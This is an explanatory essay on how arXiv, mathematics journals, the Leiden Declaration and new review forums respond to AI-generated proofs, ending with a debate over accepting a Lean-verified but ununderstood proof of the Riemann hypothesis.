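OpenAI published its unit distance proof itself, so it could choose the reviewers. Mathematicians who want to post a paper on arXiv or publish it in a journal have to meet that venue's conditions, which since 2023 have often included rules about AI. The binding rules mostly cover who can be an author and what authors must disclose. The suggestions that would do most to expose a persuasive but wrong proof are in a nonbinding declaration.

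### arXiv

Mathematicians usually post a paper on arXiv before a journal referees it. arXiv's volunteer moderators decide whether a submission is suitable, but they don't check its proofs. Authors must report significant use of generative AI and can't list an AI system as a co-author. Each author is responsible for everything in the paper, however it was produced.

In May 2026 arXiv specified a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check an LLM's output (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, arXiv will take their papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and comments the model left in the text. CERN Courier (2026) gives the example of an instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

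Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a slightly milder policy to CERN Courier in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Some of them can then submit only work that has already passed peer review, usually for their next three submissions. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed.

An algorithm screens for suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson said that testing and deploying detection tools is the hard part, because they soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt.

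Even perfect enforcement of this rule would do little about persuasive errors. An author could be banned for citing a paper that doesn't exist, as one answer in First Proof did, but the rule wouldn't have caught the gap that Abouzaid found only after a careful reading, because that gap was in the geometry. A false reference is good evidence that nobody checked the paper, but weaker evidence that the proof is wrong, since Aletheia's argument for Problem 652 held up despite containing one.

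On 1 October 2026 arXiv also limited each author to two new submissions per calendar month, with at most three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI. There used to be a practical limit on how fast a person could write papers, and moderators restricted anyone far above it. Craven thinks he could produce two papers a day. Submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

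The limit applies to each author, so the total can still grow. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, the first month under the new rule. This was about 4% more than in September, though the rise might have been larger without the cap. The rule also doesn't apply to papers that companies release on their own websites, and one author posting two papers a month would need thirty years to match the number of manuscripts OpenAI released in October.

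### What journals require

The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, requires an AI use declaration in every manuscript. Its *Submission Guidelines* require authors to be human and to take full responsibility for the paper, including its correctness and the accuracy of its citations. The AI rule is undated, but the guidelines also cover a submission system that the journal introduced in August 2026.

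The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2025, sets out the rules for its journals. BioRender's *Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM)* summarises that society's policy, last updated in October 2023. All three publishers require disclosure, but they ask for different things:

| Publisher | When authors must disclose AI use | What they must provide |
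|---|---|---|
| Annals of Mathematics | In a declaration with every manuscript | Any idea or proof that AI contributed, and where it is in the paper |
| London Mathematical Society | Whenever AI helped, even with the language | The tool's name and what it did, with further details on request |
| SIAM, according to BioRender | Whenever AI helped, even with spelling | For substantive use, the tool and version, the prompts, the content affected and, where possible, code or data |

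Knowing where AI contributed can help a referee find mistakes. A referee who knows that a model wrote the proof of Lemma 4 can check it for the rushed steps and unsupported citations that First Proof's referees kept finding. A general statement that the authors used ChatGPT is much less useful for this.

Prompts are more useful for judging how much a model did by itself. For the unit distance problem, a prompt that suggested looking for a counterexample would have given away an important part of the solution. Prompts also let other people repeat the experiment, at least if they can use the same model. But readers can check a proof without seeing the prompt, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on it.

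In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026), Qi Guo of Renmin University of China proposes that authors say what AI did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, without advertising a particular system. They could keep the technical details in a separate record. Guo also gives authors modest credit for a clear account of failed attempts. Neither the *Annals* nor the London Mathematical Society specifically asks for one, so authors can follow their disclosure rules without mentioning the wrong proofs a model produced first.

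All of this relies on authors being honest. Guo argues that nobody can reliably infer hidden AI use from prose style. Some publishers require an explicit assurance from authors. For example, the submission form for PRIMUS (2025), a journal about teaching undergraduate mathematics, includes a box where authors confirm that they will comply with Taylor & Francis's AI policy. This makes a false statement easier to punish but doesn't help anyone detect it.

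The London Mathematical Society also restricts referees, treating the upload of a submitted manuscript to an AI tool as misconduct. Referees may use AI to improve the wording of a report they have already written, but only if they enter nothing except the report and declare the use. These rules suggest that confidentiality is one of the society's concerns. The ban on uploads would also prevent referees from using AI checkers such as OSVerify, though authors can still run them before submitting.

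### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have also tried to agree on standards for the whole field. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (March 2026), Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues make recommendations on values, research practice, teaching, technology and ethics. They call, for example, for computing infrastructure designed for academic needs.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) followed on 2 June. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden, attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of 16 wrote it over the next eight months. The International Mathematical Union announced its support on the day of publication (Sorger, 2026, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*).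 The Mathlib Initiative and the Royal Dutch Mathematical Society have also endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

Signing or endorsing the declaration does not turn its recommendations into journal rules. Its recommendations that authors disclose their tools, accept sole responsibility for correctness and credit earlier work resemble existing rules. The working group also asks authors to make reviewing easier by giving precise references and, where feasible, formal proofs.

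The recommendations most relevant to wrong proofs are for mathematical organisations. Alper and colleagues want them to hold AI-generated results to standards that address the particular risks of AI. They suggest requiring a human description of the central arguments, formal verification where appropriate, comparison of theoretical and computational results, or outside review before submission. Any of these could expose an error that a disclosure statement would not reveal. A person who has to explain why a proof works may find a step that fails, and Lean would reject an invalid step however well the authors had described it. But the working group offers these as possibilities and leaves each organisation to decide what to require.

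Alper and colleagues also object to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, which often lack the information needed to evaluate the results. They want results to appear in peer-reviewed publications, with announcements only supporting them. They acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions. The *Annals*' rules bind only authors who want to publish there, so they may not affect a company that publishes its own proofs.

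### Who can be the author?

The American Mathematical Society bases its position on a February 2023 statement by the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. According to the society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. The tool also can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright, because it has no legal standing.

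These reasons for denying authorship apply more clearly to a model than to a company. OpenAI can own copyright and declare its interests, and it withdrew three faulty manuscripts within a day of releasing them. But a referee may need someone to explain a line of the argument, and the team behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof included nobody with research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. The *Annals* requires authors to be human, which excludes both the company and the model.

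Feng and colleagues would go further than requiring a human name. They would have people write the papers themselves, even when the AI's mathematics is correct. In October, OpenAI instead released its manuscripts as the work of an internal model. This is more open about where the mathematics came from, but having a person write the paper makes it more likely that somebody understands it and has checked its sources.

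A human byline doesn't guarantee that the author understands the proof. In *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026), Eric Dolores-Cuenca of Yonsei University describes how a company could sell authorship of correct papers produced with AI. Existing paper mills sell authorship of fake research. The new kind could use one AI system to find worthwhile questions, another to solve some of them and a third to formalise the proofs. Some experts he consulted thought this plausible within a few years. Journals have no step to establish whether the authors bought a paper or know what is in it, and AI detectors wouldn't help because the buyer could rewrite the text.

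Lean wouldn't stop this fraud, since the proofs would be correct. The fraud would harm honest competitors for jobs, promotions and grants. Requiring people to explain their proofs in person might expose some buyers, but Dolores-Cuenca points out that a poor talk can also come from nerves, inexperience or a language barrier.

Guo would reduce the value of such a paper by changing how mathematicians assign credit. He would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and reward what is left, such as choosing the problem or creating a useful concept. Mathematicians then wouldn't need to guess who used AI. But what AI can reproduce changes every few months, so the same work could lose most of its value between submission and a hiring committee's meeting.

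### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues warn about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something it learned in training without attributing it. Unlike an ordinary plagiarist, the human author may never have seen the source. An author could honestly declare that GPT-5 found the proof and still deprive the original mathematician of credit, as could have happened with Alon's proof about error-correcting codes.

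The London Mathematical Society requires authors to check AI-assisted work for plagiarism and cite any work the output depends on. Authors can compare the text with published papers, but this may miss an argument that reappears in different words and notation. They usually can't tell which papers influenced a model's answer, so they have to search the literature themselves, whatever the model cites.

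Alper and colleagues allow for this. They ask authors to actively look for the sources behind a result, and to say so in the paper if they can't attribute it satisfactorily. Readers would then know that an earlier proof might exist, though anyone who had found one would still go uncredited.

They also object to companies training models on papers without consent and want publishing agreements to let authors opt out. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman questions whether any of the recommendations can preserve credit for human work. That credit may inevitably be diluted if AI-generated proofs multiply faster than human ones.

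Proper citation is mainly a matter of fairness, but it requires checking sources, which can also uncover errors. In First Proof's second round, one proof cited papers for two crucial lemmas. An author who had opened those papers would probably have found neither lemma, and so would have had good reason to distrust the proof before the referees refuted one of the lemmas.

### ProofForum and MathHelm

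Journals and arXiv expect authors to check a proof before submitting it. In September 2026, Marco Trombetti, a professor at the University of Naples, introduced ProofForum, a site he developed with a few friends and colleagues for proofs that nobody has fully checked (Trombetti, 2026, *ProofForum*). People can post AI-generated results there for others to examine, correct and eventually certify as apparently sound.

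Trombetti has himself posted several papers that claim to solve open problems about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. The problems come from a collection called the Kourovka Notebook. He wrote that he hadn't checked every detail, which was "partly the point of the experiment". Readers might confirm a proof, spot an error, recognise a known result or find a useful argument in a failed paper. In September he was still hoping that somebody would read the papers.

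An unchecked proof is less misleading on a site where everybody knows it may be wrong. A public record of failures could also save other people from paying for the same attempts. But posted proofs can go unread, and Bloom expects nobody to read some of the papers already on his forum. Trombetti hopes to make checking more attractive by recording it as a separate contribution. One person might get credit for generating a result, another for verifying it and a third for turning fifty pages into five that people can understand. Whether that persuades anyone to spend a week on a stranger's proof probably depends on whether employers value the credit.

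MathHelm opened in November 2026 with a narrower purpose. Seven mathematicians and computer scientists, led by Xinyi Yuan of Peking University, set up the nonprofit forum to discuss AI-generated papers, including those in OpenAI's October release. Comments on those papers had been scattered across the internet and were easy to miss. Users can question a single step, suggest a reference or upload notes without judging the whole paper. The forum's policy forbids organisations to train AI models on what users write.

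In the founders' announcement, the writer recalls finding the whole collection intimidating and hesitating to discuss the papers before feeling sure of an opinion. This kind of intimidation has little to do with confident prose. MathHelm's invitation to post small, partial comments should help, but its request that researchers register under their real names may discourage junior mathematicians from asking questions that could turn out to be foolish. Bloom's forum allows pseudonyms, and the person who spotted the earlier solutions to Problems 333 and 281 posts there as KoishiChan.

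## Can a proof be accepted before anyone understands it?

The founders of MathHelm hope mathematicians will read AI-generated proofs and question them step by step. On one view of mathematics, a proof carries little weight until people have examined it this way. Yates partly shares this view in Live Science, drawing on Granville's doubts about famous human proofs.

Three computer scientists, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, made the best-known case for this view in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because people retell the proof, teach it, shorten it and use the result in their own work. A false theorem is unlikely to survive this process. They opposed the plan to prove by formal logic that computer programs work, because such proofs are too long and dull for anyone to retell or teach. They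 imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer has learned nothing about why the program works and, in their view, has little reason to trust it more.

The reply is that a formal proof can be accepted without human readers. Formalisation is meant "to remove expertise and persuasion from the picture", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether or not mathematicians find it interesting. Acceptance is still partly social, because people have to agree on the formal statement and trust the checker, but it no longer depends on anyone wanting to read the proof.

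### Three human precedents

Wiles's audience in 1993 had only heard lectures, and missed the gap in his proof. Nick Katz, one of the referees, exposed it that summer by going through his share of the manuscript line by line and sending Wiles questions. Wiles could answer all but one. Lean has since checked Fermat's Last Theorem too. In September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents formalised a proof in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

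According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a long list of cases and had a computer check them. Confidence grew slowly, according to Live Science, helped by a simpler computer-assisted proof in 1997 and a formally verified one in 2005. There is still no proof that a person could check without a computer, so mathematicians have accepted the theorem for decades without anyone reading the whole argument.

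In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medalist William Thurston wrote that he thought the 1970s controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem came from people's wish for a proof they could understand, and had little to do with whether the theorem was true.

The *Annals of Mathematics* published a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2005, although its referees had given up on checking all of it. Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with the help of his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The journal assigned twelve referees. After about four years they were 99% certain that the proof was correct, but they couldn't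 certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left to try. By the time the paper appeared, Hales had started a project to formalise the proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Katz and the Kepler referees had a paper to read, but Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note.

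Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose behaviour is tied to the distribution of the primes. Riemann conjectured that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line in the plane of complex numbers. If true, this would limit how irregular the primes can be. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is about 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error there can't exceed about 550, and it gives a corresponding limit however far you count.

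Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four the day after Alpöge's announcement:

| Buzzard's question | What the communities reported |
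|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and found an exact match |
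| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. The checkers also worked from an inert export, so malicious code hidden in Alpöge's files couldn't have interfered with them.

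That certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checks of both results on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted them all, and the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also found no errors. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anybody with enough computing power can repeat the checks.

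On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. The first version was therefore more than 200 times as long as necessary. Alpöge had written that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted on X that this was a joke and said he bet most of the material was unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000 pages.

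Yates had asked in a February article whether AI could convince top mathematicians. On the day of the release, he wrote in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that a claimed proof is not yet an accepted proof. A week later, his article *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) called the proof perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics. By then many people had checked the proof, though nobody had explained it.

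Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted another proof of the generalised hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the draft. Readers could follow Masullo's argument without knowing whether it was right, unlike the people checking Alpöge's proof, who knew it was right but couldn't follow it.

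### What people have understood so far

An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), outlines Alpöge's proof in three steps. The first gives an upper bound for a sum over prime powers, weighted by the von Mangoldt function, which also appears in the solution to Problem 1196. The bound holds throughout certain long stretches of numbers, which occur arbitrarily far out. The second step shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would contradict this bound. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function. A zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image to the right, which the second step rules out, so every zero in question is on the line.

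Number theorists understand the last two steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which relies on long chains of "theta lifts". These turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) wrote that, on a very early look, the argument seemed to use the full power of the Langlands program, a large network of connections between number theory and other fields.

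Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 265-page version of 22 November deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the limit in the first step and a few other estimates. It reduces the limit to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so a reader who wants to know why the limit holds has to go back to the Lean code.

Alpöge couldn't simply fill the gap, because he hadn't mastered much of the surrounding mathematics and couldn't keep up with Claude near the end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

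Tao announced the Riemann proof on his blog together with two other results that Alpöge had obtained with colleagues and AI, and ranked the three by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a result about fluids without viscosity, which came with a proof that people can read. Next was a result about ordinary fluids, whose proof was technically readable and had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last. All three had Lean proofs, so the ranking measures something other than formal verification.

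### Why truth may not be enough

Thurston thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, and that proving theorems was only part of the answer. He learned this from his early success. In the 1970s he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which split a space into layers, and within a few years other people were leaving the subject. His papers contained his results but not the way of thinking behind them. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into explaining his ideas so that others could use them to prove theorems.

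Tao has compared solving a problem to hiking to a distant place. Hikers can leave trail markers and draw maps for the people who come after them. AI is more like a helicopter that drops you at the destination, so you miss what you would have learned on the way.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes the fullest version of the argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the extra work that a quick, untidy solution leaves for later. Cohn argues that understanding is what makes an answer useful. People who lack it often ask the wrong question, so a bare answer is unlikely to be what they needed. Even a clear and beautifully written solution is only a small part of the process, he writes, because other mathematicians then have to work through the ideas for themselves, and an impenetrable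 solution is "barely progress at all".

Cohn's example of an impenetrable solution comes from a human mathematician, Shinichi Mochizuki, who has published what he says is a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers and their prime factors. Cohn hasn't studied the proof and assumes for the sake of argument that it is valid. Even then, he says, it hasn't had the impact one would hope for, because the wider community hasn't been able to understand it.

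Cohn also thinks that anyone who solves a published open problem should help others understand the solution. Mathematicians publish lists of these problems to point one another towards promising questions, so the solver has benefited from their guidance. Cohn had spent years on the eight-dimensional version of Kepler's question about oranges before Maryna Viazovska solved it. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her proof gave him new lines of work. Bloom's catalogue is one of these lists, and its users have already seen this exchange fail when people submitted AI-generated solutions they couldn't explain.

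In *This is normal bad work*, Sophie Huiberts (2026) writes that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain what they did and which steps needed new ideas. She treats this explanation as a condition of acceptance. Journals send poorly explained papers back, and the ideas don't enter the canon until authors fix the explanation. She accuses OpenAI of ignoring this duty in its October release.

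The work goes undone partly because it earns little credit. Cohn observes that mathematicians get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, though he expects this to change. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" academic credit similar to what people have received for proving an open problem. Tao wants the same shift in emphasis. He calls the last stage of a theorem's development "canonicalization", when mathematicians give it "its right proof rather than its first proof".

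The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and question whether the word "proof" should apply at all. They argue that proofs are special because each mathematician can, in principle, check one alone, and so has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on trusting anyone. For that, they say, people must be able to grasp and share the proof.

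But anybody can run Rubinstein's scripts and rely on software and hardware instead of Alpöge's word. Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem had no comparable way to check Wiles's argument, so they took the experts' word for it. The philosophers' objection is stronger as a complaint about what people have learned from the Riemann proof so far than as a reason to doubt the theorem.

### What the replies establish

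Buzzard replies that mathematicians already accept proofs that no single person understands. Examples include his paper with twenty authors and the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The proof of the classification covers tens of thousands of pages, and no one had fully understood it. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised it in November 2026, the company found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable, Quanta Magazine reported. The errors support Granville's suspicion about published proofs, but the theorem mathematicians had relied on was true.

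These examples don't quite match the Riemann proof, because somebody understood each part of them. When Alpöge released his proof, there were large parts that no human had understood. The four-colour theorem is closer, because nobody read all the cases, though people knew why checking them was enough. People also know why the limit in the first step of the Riemann proof is enough, but that limit isn't a list of routine cases, and it may well contain ideas that number theorists would want for other problems.

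Lackenby conceded that a machine that finds and verifies a proof alone will still have proved something. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is immediately useful because mathematicians have spent decades proving theorems that assume it. In 1997, for example, Jean-Marc Deshouillers and three colleagues showed that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. That condition can now be dropped without anyone having to understand Alpöge's argument. Harald Helfgott had already proved the result without assuming the hypothesis, but his argument grew to more than 500 pages and was verified in Lean only in November 2026.

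AI can also help explain proofs. Rubinstein started his guide within a day of the announcement, and Sernau's shorter proof at least gives people less code to study. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October human experts had already unpacked an AI-generated proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. That statement is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it rules out zeros only beyond some fixed distance from the line.

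An explanation written by AI brings back the original difficulty, though, because it is fluent prose that Lean hasn't checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to its Lean proof. Someone could study the written proof for weeks and believe they understood why the theorem is true when they didn't. Rubinstein limits this risk by stating what his guide takes from the Lean code and listing what he hasn't proved.

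### Accepting a theorem and valuing its proof

Accepting a theorem as true is different from accepting its proof as a contribution to mathematics, and distinguishing the two resolves much of this disagreement. Mathematicians accept a theorem as true when they are willing to build on it. A proof is a contribution if it adds to what they know how to do. Buzzard and Lackenby are mostly talking about truth, and Thurston and Cohn about contribution, so they can all be right about the Riemann hypothesis.

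Mathematicians can accept a proof before anyone understands it well enough to find its mistake, and a mistaken proof can still contain useful ideas. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians believed it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Kempe's method was still good. Heawood used it to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken built on it in 1976. Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was also wrong as it stood, but it already contained many ideas that number theorists wanted. If mathematicians had dismissed every proof with a gap as worthless, they would have lost the ideas in both.

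In the opposite case, where a theorem is certainly true but nobody can explain why, the value of the proof depends on how much other mathematics depends on the result. Much depends on the Riemann hypothesis, but very little depends on most Erdős problems, which, as with Cohn's lists, are valuable mainly for what people learn by solving them. An unexplained Lean proof is therefore worth much less for an obscure Erdős problem than for the Riemann hypothesis, although Lean checks both equally reliably.

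Even a readable proof may contribute little. The solution to Problem 728 is correct but mostly used a familiar method, whereas the unit distance counterexample gave mathematicians ideas that they soon used on other problems. Lean has verified that Astra's disproof of Problem 1 is correct, but nobody can say whether it contains an idea that works elsewhere until somebody understands it.
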